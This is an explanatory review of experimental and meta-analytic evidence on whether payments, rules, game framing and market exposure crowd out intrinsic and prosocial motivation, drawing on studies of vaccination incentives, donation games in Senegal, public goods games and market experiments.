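Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, cover how payment affects motivation. They seem to reach conflicting conclusions partly because they measure different things.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 studies of intrinsic motivation in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. Their main measure was free choice, meaning how much people kept doing a task after the reward ended and they could do something else. Compared with no reward, rewards for taking part in a task reduced free choice by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. If results follow a bell curve, a reduction of 0.40 means that the average rewarded person later does less of the task than about two-thirds of unrewarded people.

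Rewards had less effect on how interesting people said the task was than on free choice, with a d of −0.15 when the reward was for taking part and −0.17 when it was for finishing. Praise instead raised free choice, with a d of 0.33. Tangible rewards tended to harm children's motivation more than college students'.

The psychologists Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded in 1994 that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. Deci and his colleagues objected that the average behind this conclusion included dull tasks, in which people had no interest to lose. Both sides found that praise increases intrinsic motivation, and that a tangible reward reduces it if people expect the reward and get it simply for doing something they already enjoy. They disagreed mainly about how often rewards outside the laboratory are given this way.

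None of this shows whether people perform worse while they are still receiving a reward. Cerasoli and colleagues (2014), in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, examined 183 samples with more than 212,000 people at school, at work and in physical activities. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not they had an incentive. Intrinsic motivation was better at predicting the quality of their work, while incentives were better at predicting the quantity. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance less strongly when the incentive depended directly on performance, which Cerasoli and colleagues compared to crowding-out. But this could also happen if a bonus gets everyone to work hard, because motivated people would then stand out less even if they were as motivated as ever.

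*Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) examined whether pay improves performance. It collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies and corrected them for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour clear and expected results. Small studies give imprecise estimates, so they reach a clear result only when the estimate is large. If small studies report larger effects than big ones, other small studies with weaker results have probably gone unreported. Cala and colleagues found this pattern and concluded that the economics literature exaggerates the benefits of pay. After correction, the average effect was close to zero in field experiments and very weak in laboratory experiments, where the correlation was 0.07.

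An average near zero could mean that crowding-out cancels the ordinary effect of pay. If so, pay should work well for dull tasks, but Cala and colleagues found little sign of that. They suggest that rewards may distract people from their work, or that the studies measured performance badly. They also point out that none of the psychologists' meta-analyses corrected for publication bias. The effects of −0.28 to −0.40 may therefore be too large.

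Governments and charities often pay farmers, herders and fishers to protect forests, water or wildlife, and critics fear that people will stop caring for nature when the payments end. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments in which 2,894 people who use such resources made 44,540 decisions. On average, payments increased conservation while they lasted and did not reduce it afterwards. Vorlaufer and colleagues warn that the design of these experiments makes it hard to know how far the result applies to real programmes, which may run for years.

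### Paying people to taste cookies

Small samples are a particular problem in the psychologists' experiments. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 tests of whether pay harms performance on enjoyable tasks and found that the typical sample was only 15 people. Researchers had measured time spent, output or speed, but never all three. If a researcher records only time, someone who solves the same number of puzzles faster will seem to have lost interest.

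Esteves-Sorenson and Broce ran their own test with volunteers who thought they were tasting and rating cookies for market research. Some learned at the start of the first session that they would earn 75 cents a cookie, and at the start of the second that the pay had ended. Others were never paid. In *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, Esteves-Sorenson told Madrian that paid tasters rated 62 per cent more cookies than unpaid tasters in the first session and worked 29 per cent faster. In the second session they still rated slightly more, but their ratings seemed sloppier, and she thought they might have been retaliating for the loss of pay. Another group knew from the start that they would be paid only in the first session, and did not perform worse in the second either.

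This experiment casts doubt on the idea that pay routinely spoils enjoyable activities. It is less informative about moral motives, because people don't eat cookies out of a sense of duty.

### How payment can work and still weaken motives

An incentive can raise effort and still crowd out some motivation, so the extra cookies in the first session do not show that pay left the tasters' enjoyment intact. Researchers would also need to know how many cookies the pay would have added by itself.

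Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, designed a payment that should not have changed most people's donations. They asked 2,058 people in rural Senegal to divide money between themselves and a local mosque, school or health facility. In the unpaid game, each person started with 1,200 CFA francs, about $2. In the paid game, each started with 1,000 francs and received a 200-franc bonus for donating at least 200. Someone who gave 500 francs kept 700 in either game. A person who gave between 200 and 1,000 francs in the unpaid game therefore had no financial reason to change her donation in the paid one.

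The 1,792 people in that range gave an average of 441 francs without the bonus and 386 with it, a fall of 13 per cent. Lancker and colleagues concluded that the bonus had reduced the satisfaction people got from giving, even from the part of their gift that earned them nothing. Their experiment was built to isolate this effect, which is the failure of separability that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes described.

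The order of the games complicates the result. Everyone played both, and the interviewers were supposed to decide the order by coin toss, but 69 per cent of people played the unpaid game first. People also tended to give less in whichever game they played second. When Lancker and colleagues adjusted for the order, the fall shrank from 56 francs to 36, or about 8 per cent. Most of the decline occurred among people who played the unpaid game first.

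The smaller starting sum is another possible explanation. In the whole sample, people gave 40 per cent of the most they could give in the unpaid game and 41 per cent in the paid game, as if they were donating a fixed share. Lancker and colleagues reject this explanation because it should have reduced paid donations whichever game came first, and donations did not fall among people who played the paid game first. But these people also gave less in their second game, the unpaid one, and that drop could have offset the effect of the smaller starting sum. A version in which everyone starts with the same sum would settle the question.

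A smaller experiment found crowding-out alongside a positive effect. In *Incentives and prosocial discomfort*, Steward, Macis and colleagues (2026) offered 31 people a mild electric shock in return for a donation of between nothing and $20 to a charity of their choice. In one phase, they also offered participants up to $10 for themselves. Larger payments made people more willing to accept a shock, but also made the size of the donation matter less to their decision. A payment of $2 sometimes had no effect. Donations may have mattered less partly because people accepted about 81 per cent of the offers that included any money, which left little room for larger donations to raise acceptance. Steward and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because they also found it where acceptance was well below 100 per cent.

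### Paying people to be vaccinated

Critics of vaccination payments feared that the money would make people less willing to be vaccinated without payment, weaken their sense of duty and suggest that the vaccine was dangerous. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023), in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, looked for all of these effects in Sweden. In an earlier trial, researchers had offered 1,131 randomly chosen people 200 kronor (about $24) for a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, while 3,888 others received no offer. The offer raised uptake by 4 percentage points within a month.

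Schneider and colleagues followed both groups through official vaccination records and surveys. People who had received the offer were no less likely to take a second or third dose without payment. They were also no less likely to feel a moral duty to be vaccinated, to trust the people providing the vaccine or to think it was safe. On the index of moral duty, the groups differed by 0.001 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.085. For each of 21 outcomes, the researchers could rule out harm as large as 0.2 standard deviations, half the effect that Deci and colleagues reported for rewards for taking part. In a second study, they told some Americans about their state's vaccination payments and again found no harm.

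A larger trial, with 5,324 Swedes, confirmed that payment could raise vaccination without discouraging later doses. *Incentives to Vaccinate* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2024) reported that offering about $20 for a booster raised uptake by 13 percentage points in the short run and 9 in the long run. A revised version, *Incentives, Surrogates, and Long-run Vaccination* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2026), reported that uptake was still 8.6 points higher after 22 months. The payment did not make people less likely to take another booster a year later.

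The Swedish results may not generalize. Comerford, in *It Remains an Open Question Whether Financial Incentives for Vaccination Diminish Trust*, points out that 73 per cent of the Swedes in the first trial got vaccinated without payment. By the time payment was offered, the vaccine had been in use for months and people had made up their minds about its safety. If a government paid people to take a newly approved vaccine, they might infer from the payment that it was risky.

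Huynh, Jacinto and Huynh (2025), in *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation*, did find harm among 513 vaccine-hesitant American adults, whom they asked to consider a payment for a COVID-19 vaccine. One in seven were willing to be vaccinated without payment but declined when they considered being paid. Thinking about payment also lowered the share who thought the vaccine was safe by 9 percentage points, and positive attitudes to vaccination as a way of helping others by 10. The harm was concentrated among men, ethnic minorities and people who already trusted the vaccine less. Seitz, Shimizutani and Yamada found that offers of money reduced intention to be vaccinated by up to 22 per cent in Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan, but had no meaningful effect in Tajikistan.

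These results fit Comerford's objection, but they concern what people said they would do. Campos-Mercade and colleagues also asked their Swedish participants about their intentions. Their answers suggested that most of the incentives would have no effect on uptake and that one, a donation to charity, would reduce it. In fact, every incentive raised uptake in the first month.

The Swedish payments were also one-off offers, and regular rewards may have different effects. Karing, Finetti and Kuloszewski (2024), in *Incentives and Motivation Crowd-Out*, studied a two-year programme in Sierra Leone that gave children coloured bracelets when they came for routine vaccinations at randomly chosen clinics. Three years after the original study, they checked whether parents brought their next child on time.

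Some clinics gave children a bracelet at the first visit, and others also let them exchange it for a new colour at the fourth. Neither scheme had much effect while it lasted. Yet parents who had taken part later made 5 per cent fewer timely visits with their next child under the simple scheme and 11 per cent fewer under the exchange scheme, compared with similar parents at clinics that never gave bracelets. A study that ended with the programme would have missed this decline. Parents who lived in the same communities but had no newborn during the programme showed no such decline, so changes in the clinics or in local norms are an unlikely explanation. The affected parents delayed vaccination but did not refuse it, and by the age of 15 months their children were about as likely to be vaccinated as others.

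A third kind of bracelet changed colour only when a child had received all five vaccines on time, which parents regarded as a sign of a caring family. It raised timely visits by 9 per cent during the programme. Afterwards visits fell by 3 per cent, which could easily be chance. Karing and colleagues conclude that rewards that let parents show they care do not crowd out motivation. That may be right, but the 3 per cent fall is not very different from the 5 per cent fall they found for the simplest bracelet.

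### When crowding-out is more likely

In Senegal, people who gave more in the unpaid game cut their donations by more when they received a bonus, which fits earlier evidence that crowding-out is greater among people who care more. Some of this pattern would be expected even without crowding-out, because people who are unusually generous on one occasion tend to be less so on the next. Better evidence comes from *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior*, which reports three experiments with 2,203 people and a fundraising campaign among 22,468 alumni. In these studies, drawing attention to an incentive worked better on people with little wish to help than on people with a strong one.

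The size of the payment also matters. Payments have most clearly backfired when they were very small, such as 1 per cent of a charity collection, while the Swedish payments of $20 or more raised vaccination rates. This fits categorical crowding-out, which a large enough payment can outweigh. However, many small payments do no visible harm.

The effect of a payment also depends on what people think it means. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* says that a reward's success depends partly on how it is framed and whether people are used to such rewards. The vaccination studies suggest that a payment is safer when people already trust what they are being paid to do. The French fine may have worked partly because the town explained it as a matter of respect for staff.

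Lancker and colleagues advise particular care where people already contribute without payment, especially if many of them give more than the payment would cover. The villager, who does three units of work unpaid, is in this position. A small subsidy would be more likely to work for a job that nobody in the village now volunteers to do.

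## Do incentives change values or only beliefs?

Suppose the villager does less work on the path once the council starts paying her. She may now care less about the village. The payment may instead have convinced her that the work is less useful than she thought, or that her neighbours are about to do less of it. Economists call this an identification problem, because several causes would produce the same behaviour.

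The earlier calculations left out what she expects of her neighbours. To include it, let her contribution be

c = v + m × b,

where b is the average contribution she expects from the others, m is how much more she gives for each unit she expects from them, and v is what she would give if she expected nothing. With v = 4, m = 0.4 and b = 10, she contributes 8. After the incentive, leaving aside its direct financial effect, she contributes 5. A change in any one of the three numbers could explain the fall:

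| What changed | Her contribution now | Her contribution if she learns that others give 20 |
|---|---|---|
| m fell from 0.4 to 0.1 | 5 | 6 |
| b fell from 10 to 2.5 | 5 | 12 |
| v fell from 4 to 1 | 5 | 9 |

A fall in m means she has become less willing to match what others do, which is a change in values. A fall in b is a change in belief. A fall in v could be either, since she might care less about the path or think repairing it does less good. The council needs to know which has happened, because publishing how much everyone works can win her back if she has only underestimated her neighbours, but will achieve little if she no longer wants to match them.

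### Measuring beliefs and values separately

The obvious way to measure beliefs is to ask people what they expect. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, paid students to predict the average contribution of the other players in a public goods game. Each student named a range and earned money only if the true average fell inside it, with more money for a narrower range.

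*Social Framing Effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson, Mollerstrom and colleagues, 2012) lists several problems with data on reported beliefs. Stating a belief before acting may change how people act, while people who state it afterwards may adjust it to fit what they did. The belief they report may also differ from the one that guided their choice. People also tend to judge others by themselves. If an incentive made someone less generous, she might then expect less generosity from others, and the change in her values would have caused the change in her beliefs.

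A second method is to ask participants what they would contribute at each level of others' contributions. In a game where everyone has 20 points, a participant fills in a table stating what she would give if the others gave 0 on average, 1, and so on up to 20. The experimenter then carries out one randomly chosen player's table, so the answers have real consequences. Because the table specifies what the others give, her answers don't depend on her guess about it. They show v and m directly, but not why she holds to those numbers. Someone might match less because she has become more selfish, because she has come to think that matching isn't normal among people like these, or because she has only now understood that she earns more by giving nothing.

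Researchers can also remove the other player's choice. In a dictator game the giver has no move to predict, so if an incentive or a description changes her gift, it probably isn't because she expects her partner to behave differently. She may still have beliefs about what the recipient expects and what most people would think proper. The dictator game also can't detect every change in values. It measures something like v, so it would miss an institution's effect if people became less willing to return a favour but gave the same amount to someone who had done nothing for them.

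Finally, researchers can remove the incentive and watch what people do next, preferably with strangers. This rules out fear of a fine and anything participants have learned about particular partners as explanations, but not more general lessons. The parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the fine ended, but they may still have believed what they had learned from it about the owner. Someone who spends an hour among cooperative people may also expect more cooperation from the next group. An experiment is therefore more convincing if it combines this test with a table of conditional contributions.

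### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

Some of the best work on this problem changes only the name of a game, which leaves the players' financial incentives the same. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American college students and Israeli trainee pilots play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some played it as the Wall Street Game and others as the Community Game (in Hebrew, the Bursa Game and the Kommuna Game). Players cooperated more in the Community Game, and the name made far more difference than outside observers had predicted. Players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate.

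The trainee pilots also expected more cooperation from each other in the Kommuna Game, which weakens the result as evidence that a situation can bring out different motives in the same person. If people want to cooperate with cooperators, the name could have changed their behaviour through that expectation alone. Repeated play makes the result even harder to interpret, because a selfish player might also cooperate in early rounds to encourage a partner.

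Ellingsen and his colleagues therefore had 448 Swedish students play a single round of a two-player game. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 kronor, and if both defected, each earned 20. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned 5 and the defector 80. When the researchers called this the Stock Market Game, 26.4 per cent of students cooperated, compared with 44.9 per cent when they called it the Community Game.

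In another version, a computer chose for the second person, who knew nothing about the game. The computer cooperated as often as real players had under the same name. The students knew this procedure but not the rate. The name had almost no effect, with 26.8 per cent cooperating in the Stock Market Game and 28.7 per cent in the Community Game. This suggests that the word "community" did not simply make people more generous, since it should then have done so here as well.

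But a simple explanation based on beliefs does not easily explain this result either. Students who expected more cooperation from players of the Community Game should have expected more from a computer that copied them. Ellingsen and colleagues considered two other explanations. The first was that students cooperated to impress their partner, but when the researchers let the passive person see both the game and the choice in a test with 137 more students, the name still made no difference. The second was that people want to be kind to someone who is probably kind too, and when a computer chooses for someone, that person has had no chance to be kind.

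In their last experiment, Ellingsen and colleagues had the players move in turn. The second player said what he would do if the first cooperated and if the first defected, so he did not have to guess the first player's move. If the game's name changed how much he wanted to cooperate, he should have returned cooperation more often in the Community Game. But second players returned cooperation at almost exactly the same rate under both names. They concluded that names work through beliefs. On their account, when two people each want to cooperate only if the other does, they need some sign of what the other will do, which the name provides.

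This result does not settle the question, because only about 68 second players faced each name. A sample that small could easily miss an effect of 14 percentage points, which the first experiment had found at the same business school.

Dictator games provide a further test. In three large experiments published in 2013, changing the name of the dictator game did not change how much people gave. In *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019) compared the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game directly, describing the same decision either as a transfer to the other person or as a transfer away from that person. In the prisoner's dilemma, players cooperated more than twice as much under the first description and expected more cooperation. In the dictator game, neither gifts nor expectations differed significantly.

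The direction of the effect also helps show whether a game's name changes values or beliefs. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more when the game had the Wall Street name, and the difference disappeared once the researchers took players' beliefs into account. *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play* (2010) likewise found that descriptions changed what players expected of each other. Its participants gave less under a community label than under a neutral one, and Ellingsen and colleagues attribute this to the participants' low opinion of their own community. A name that simply awakened community spirit would not reduce giving, but one that reminded people of their neighbours might.

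Wording sometimes affects how much people give in dictator games. In *Mine, Ours or Yours?*, small differences between standard sets of instructions moved the average gift from 35 to 52 per cent of the money. Participants gave more when the instructions led them to see the task as dividing money rather than being generous with their own. Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019), in *Rhetoric matters*, found that wording can bring to mind a norm, which then influences the choice. The wording may change the giver's idea of what the situation requires, even if she has learned nothing about her partner.

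### Resentment of control

Unlike a name, an incentive can carry a threat, because it often comes from someone with power over the person it is meant to influence. In Falk and Kosfeld's (2006) game, a worker has 120 units, and each unit he passes to his employer is worth two to her. Most workers passed on less when the employer set a minimum. The worker moves second, so he doesn't have to predict what she will do.

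Whether an employer benefits from controlling her workers depends on who they are. Suppose half of them would give nothing if left alone and the other half would give 30, for an average of 15. A minimum of 10 raises the first group's contribution to 10. If resentment cuts the second group's contribution to 15, the average falls to 12.5 and the employer loses. If resentment cuts it only to 24, the average rises to 17 and she gains despite the resentment.

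Later experiments have mostly found the milder reaction. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the version with a minimum of 10 and also saw workers hold back, but described their replication as unsuccessful. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran four repetitions with 476 people and largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to undermine its benefits significantly. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the evidence from laboratories in different countries as mixed.

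Ziegelmeyer and colleagues noticed that their participants' answers to a questionnaire about imaginary workplaces resembled those in the original study, even though their behaviour in the game did not. They then ran the game with 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose. This time the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed its benefits. People may find it easier to resent control when acting on that resentment costs them no money, so surveys probably exaggerate how much control backfires.

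Even where workers do hold back, their values need not have changed. A worker who has always wanted to be generous to people who trust him will give less if he takes the minimum as a sign of distrust, as most did in the original experiment. He may also dislike being controlled, but he would have had that dislike before the experiment.

### After the rule has gone

Engl, Riedl and Weber looked for changes that last after a rule ends and reach people it never covered. They report the full results in a working paper first issued in 2017. In the main experiment, 272 students in Maastricht and Zurich formed groups of four and played two identical public goods games side by side for 20 rounds. Each student had 20 points per game in each round.

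Some groups played both games without a rule. In others, the experimenters imposed a minimum of 20 points in the first game only, and anyone who gave less lost all income from that game for the round. A third set of groups voted in every round on a minimum for the first game only, and the lowest number that any member proposed became the rule.

The imposed minimum raised contributions by 11.12 points in the game it covered and by 3.38 points in the free game, which is 30 per cent of the direct effect. For the minimum that groups voted on, the figures were 8.12 and 3.12 points, or 38 per cent. The extra points came mainly from students who would have given something anyway. If students had strongly resented the rule, contributions in the free game should have fallen. But the rule applied to everyone and came from the experimenters or the whole group, so it did not single anyone out as untrustworthy.

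After the 20 rounds, the students played once more with the same partners and once with strangers, both times without any rule. They also stated their beliefs and filled in a table of conditional contributions, as they had at the start. The table below gives the averages in points. A student who matched the others at every level would have an average conditional contribution of 10.

| | No rule | Imposed minimum | Minimum by vote |
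|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution with strangers | 8.65 | 10.30 | 11.37 |
| Contribution expected from strangers | 9.78 | 11.74 | 11.96 |
| Conditional contribution at the start | 7.86 | 8.48 | 7.95 |
| Conditional contribution with strangers afterwards | 5.76 | 7.64 | 7.20 |

Students who had lived with a rule expected larger contributions from strangers and were more willing to match them. Both differences were statistically significant for both kinds of rule, but the difference in actual contributions to strangers was significant only for the groups that had voted. Engl and colleagues concluded that institutions affect preferences as well as beliefs.

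The rows for conditional contributions suggest that the rules prevented a decline in cooperation rather than increasing it. Students with a rule stayed about as willing to match others' contributions as they had been at the start, while students without one became much less willing. Those without a rule had watched average contributions fall from more than 11 points to about 5, which may have made them like cooperation less. They may also have learned that they earned more by giving nothing, which would have been harder to notice under a rule.

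Two further versions, with 192 new students, gave weaker results. In one, groups chose by majority between a minimum of 0 and a minimum of 20, and the higher minimum applied in 93 per cent of rounds. This was almost the same rule as the imposed minimum, yet contributions to the free game rose by only 0.71 points, which could be due to chance. In the other, the experimenters imposed a minimum that rose over time as the voted one had, and the effect on the free game grew with it. Afterwards, students in neither version were significantly more willing to match strangers' contributions than students who had never had a rule. Engl and colleagues could not explain why the majority vote had so little effect.

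There is some evidence that a rule changes beliefs before anyone has seen it work. In the first round, students under the imposed minimum expected others to give 12.4 points to the free game, compared with 11.3 among students without a rule, a difference of borderline statistical significance. An additional task measured how willing students were to follow a pointless rule at their own expense. Those who were more willing did not respond more strongly to the minimum, so a general habit of obedience is unlikely to explain the response.

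Other experiments have found that habits carry over from one game to the next. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand used prisoner's dilemmas to establish norms of cooperation in some groups and defection in others. Engl and colleagues report that this changed how readily people punished uncooperative behaviour in later games. People punish in response to what someone else has done, so the decision depends less on predicting others' behaviour than a decision to contribute does. But it may still depend on what they have come to regard as normal.

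Peysakhovich and Rand propose that people turn whatever usually works into a rule of thumb and keep applying it where it no longer works. If so, people who rely more on intuition should do this more. Engl and colleagues checked this with a short test of whether students stop to question an appealing wrong answer. Students who did worse on the test responded more strongly to the imposed minimum, as the theory predicts, but their response was not significantly stronger under any of the other three versions of the rule.

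### Changes in values that remain

Renaming a game changes behavior mostly by changing players' beliefs. The effects shrink or vanish when players don't need to guess what a partner will do, and they can reverse when people think badly of the group that the name brings to mind. Workers' reaction to control depends largely on what they infer about their employer. The day-care fine is no better as evidence of changed values, and there was no measurable loss of motivation in the Swedish vaccination study.

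The drop in donations in Senegal is harder to attribute to beliefs about other people, because the bonus gave donors little reason to expect less of their neighbours. But a bonus for giving at least 200 francs may have led donors to think that 200 was enough. The bicycle messengers seem to have been less willing to return a favour, but it is less certain that their pay caused this.

The conditional contributions in Engl, Riedl and Weber's main experiment are therefore the best laboratory evidence that an institution can affect values. The researchers assigned the rules at random, held others' contributions fixed and tested people with strangers after the rule had ended. But the whole session took only about two and a half hours, and the effect did not appear in the two later versions of the experiment. The effect also came from a rule that preserved cooperation, so it does not show that a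 payment can destroy it.

None of these methods can fully separate valuing cooperation from believing that cooperation is normal. A researcher could get closer by telling participants, after the rule had ended, how much people outside the experiment give and how much they approve of giving. If the groups then behaved alike, they had probably differed only in their beliefs. If they still behaved differently, a change in values would be the more likely explanation.

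## Do markets change social preferences?

Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that commerce makes people gentler. Marx thought it reduces people's ties with one another to self-interest. People may live with a market all their lives, so it has far longer to change them than a rule in a twenty-round game. Its effects are also harder to study, because researchers can rarely decide who has access to a market.

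### Fair offers in small-scale societies

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) reports on games that Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Their main game was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, here worth a day or two's wages. The other player can accept or reject the offer, and if he rejects it, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the second player would accept any offer and the first would offer as little as possible.

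Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. In industrial societies, the average is typically about 44 per cent. The researchers ranked the societies by how much people relied on markets in daily life and by how much they gained from working together. The two rankings explained 68 per cent of the variation in average offers and contributed about equally. A person's sex, age and relative wealth did not help predict their offer.

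Players seemed to interpret the game by comparing it to a familiar situation. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. Orma herders in Kenya named the public goods game after harambee, the village collections that pay for schools and roads, and contributed generously. Daily life may therefore have taught people lasting values, or it may have taught them a set of customs, one of which the game brought to mind.

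In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) measured market integration more precisely, as the share of its calories that a household buys instead of growing, hunting or fishing. They studied 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new to the project. The average share ranged from zero among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, to 100 per cent in Accra and Missouri. Participants played the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a game in which an onlooker could pay to fine the giver.

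Where the share of calories that people bought was 20 percentage points higher, they offered about 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the money, after adjustment for income, wealth, education, religion and community size. Average gifts in the dictator game ranged from 26 to 47 per cent, and market integration accounted for about half of the variation between populations. Fear of punishment does not explain the link, since nobody can punish the giver in a dictator game. In the other two games, the link was just as strong after adjustment for how readily each population punished low offers.

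But the games are played for cash with an anonymous partner, so they measure only how people treat strangers. In an essay for Evonomics, Henrich points out that they do not measure generosity to family or loyalty to friends. The Hadza share meat extensively within their camps, though often reluctantly, so a hunter who offers a stranger little may still give away much of his catch.

A comparison of societies cannot show that markets made people fairer, since fairness may have come first and made trade easier. Markets also tend to develop alongside towns, courts and schools, any of which could affect how people behave, and people who are comfortable with strangers may move to places with more trade. Henrich and his colleagues proposed that markets and norms of fairness had spread together, each helping the other. To isolate the effect of markets, researchers need to study people whose exposure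 to them did not depend on their values.

### Behaviour inside a market

In a laboratory, an experimenter can decide who trades. Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, used surplus mice from animal research that would otherwise have been killed. Some participants chose alone between €10 and saving a mouse. Others bargained in pairs, as a buyer and a seller, over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal.

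Of those who chose alone, 46 per cent took the money, while 72 per cent of sellers who bargained with a buyer accepted €10 or less. The figure was 76 per cent in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. When the choice did not involve morality, it made little difference whether people traded or chose alone. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

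They also found that the price of a mouse's life fell sharply in the larger market. This is weak evidence of moral decline, because competition among sellers lowers the price of almost anything. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the experiment as a whole supported the opposite conclusion.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed another problem. People deciding alone chose once, while the pairs bargained for ten rounds. Falk and Szech had counted a seller as willing to let the mouse die for €10 if he accepted that much or less in any round, so sellers had ten chances to accept.

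Bartling and colleagues ran a new experiment with 404 students who made decisions and 200 passive partners. The students could give up a donation of 60 Swiss francs, rather than a mouse, in return for a share of 20 francs. The donation was enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In a separate group of 62 students, 61 expected most others to consider taking the money wrong. Some of the 404 students bargained with a partner over how to divide the 20 francs. Others decided alone which divisions to accept, and the rest of the money went to a passive partner. In each condition, some students played one round and others played ten. The table shows the proportion willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less, based on each student's lowest price.

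| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing one round of individual decisions with ten rounds in a market reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly, but the market made no significant difference when both groups played the same number of rounds.

Playing ten rounds did not gradually wear down the students' values either, since their choices stayed much the same on average throughout. Much of the increase came from students who kept changing their minds. About 60 per cent of those who decided alone for ten rounds named different prices in different rounds. Based on their lowest prices, 89.5 per cent of these students would give up the donation for 10 francs or less, compared with 42.1 per cent based on their highest. They may have felt that a generous choice in one round excused a selfish one in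 another. When Bartling and colleagues used each student's median price, the shares for ten rounds fell to 57.1 per cent for students deciding alone and 56.6 per cent for those in the market.

Bartling and colleagues' method could have hidden some harm caused by the market. A student who would have settled for 8 francs might have got 12 by bargaining, and would then have seemed less willing to give up the donation than she was. To check this, they counted everyone who accepted any amount up to 20 francs, and the market still made no significant difference. But two people dividing 20 francs don't face competition from other traders, which is much of what people fear about markets. Bartling and colleagues say they have shown only that the mouse experiment does not support its conclusion. They say markets might still erode values in other ways.

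Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked research teams around the world to design online experiments testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs at the same time, with 18,123 participants. They chose the designs before anyone knew the results and reported all 45, so no team could leave out a disappointing result.

On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations, a very small effect. Competition was clearly harmful in four designs and clearly beneficial in one. The results varied more than chance alone could explain, and Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs. If these effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. A team that ran only one experiment could therefore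 easily reach the wrong conclusion about competition in general, however many participants it recruited.

The average effect may also be slightly too high. In four designs, dropout rates differed between the competition and control groups, and excluding these designs reduces the average to about 0.065. The half of the designs that other teams had rated most highly gave no clear evidence of harm.

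These designs also measured different things. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and in the competition they earned an extra 70 pence if they reported more than a rival. Competition therefore raised the reward for lying, so people could lie more without caring less about honesty. In another, groups of 25 people competed for a £10 prize by positioning sliders on a screen, and each then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity. Giving less could not help anyone win, so this design comes closer to testing whether competition changes what people want. Good or bad behaviour affected the chance of winning in 26 designs but not in the other 19. Huber and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of design, but they had too few designs to detect a modest one.

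### Values carried out of the market

Even the charity experiment measured generosity only minutes after the competition. To study the effects of years of trading, Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023), in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, gave 543 people in 13 Greenlandic villages a chance to break a rule at someone else's expense. Some of the villagers work in the market economy, and others live mainly by traditional subsistence. Those in the market economy behaved more morally towards anonymous others. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), people in the market economy also applied the same standards more widely, while those outside it favoured fellow villagers.

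Comparing neighbours rules out many differences between societies, such as laws and climate, as explanations. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco also checked that childhood background, family structure and contact with the outside world did not explain the result. But the villagers were not randomly assigned to the market economy, and those who already felt at ease with strangers may have been more likely to join it.

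Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, used a catalogue of traditional stories from 943 pre-industrial societies. He measured how many concepts related to trade and money appeared in each society's stories, and how far the stories emphasised universalist values, such as fairness and tolerance, over loyalty to family and community. Societies that scored one standard deviation higher on the market measure scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on universalism. They also scored higher on trust, helpfulness and emotions such as guilt. To look for a causal effect, Enke used geography, and the links remained when he compared only societies within 100 kilometres of each other.

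To test whether markets had caused the difference, Enke used only the variation in markets that geography could predict. His predictors were how close a society was to trade routes that existed before 600 or before 1700, and how varied the surrounding landscape was. People who live near different kinds of land have more to exchange, and a society is unlikely to have settled near varied landscape because of its moral values. With this method, the estimated effect of markets on universalism was more than three times as large as in the simple comparison.

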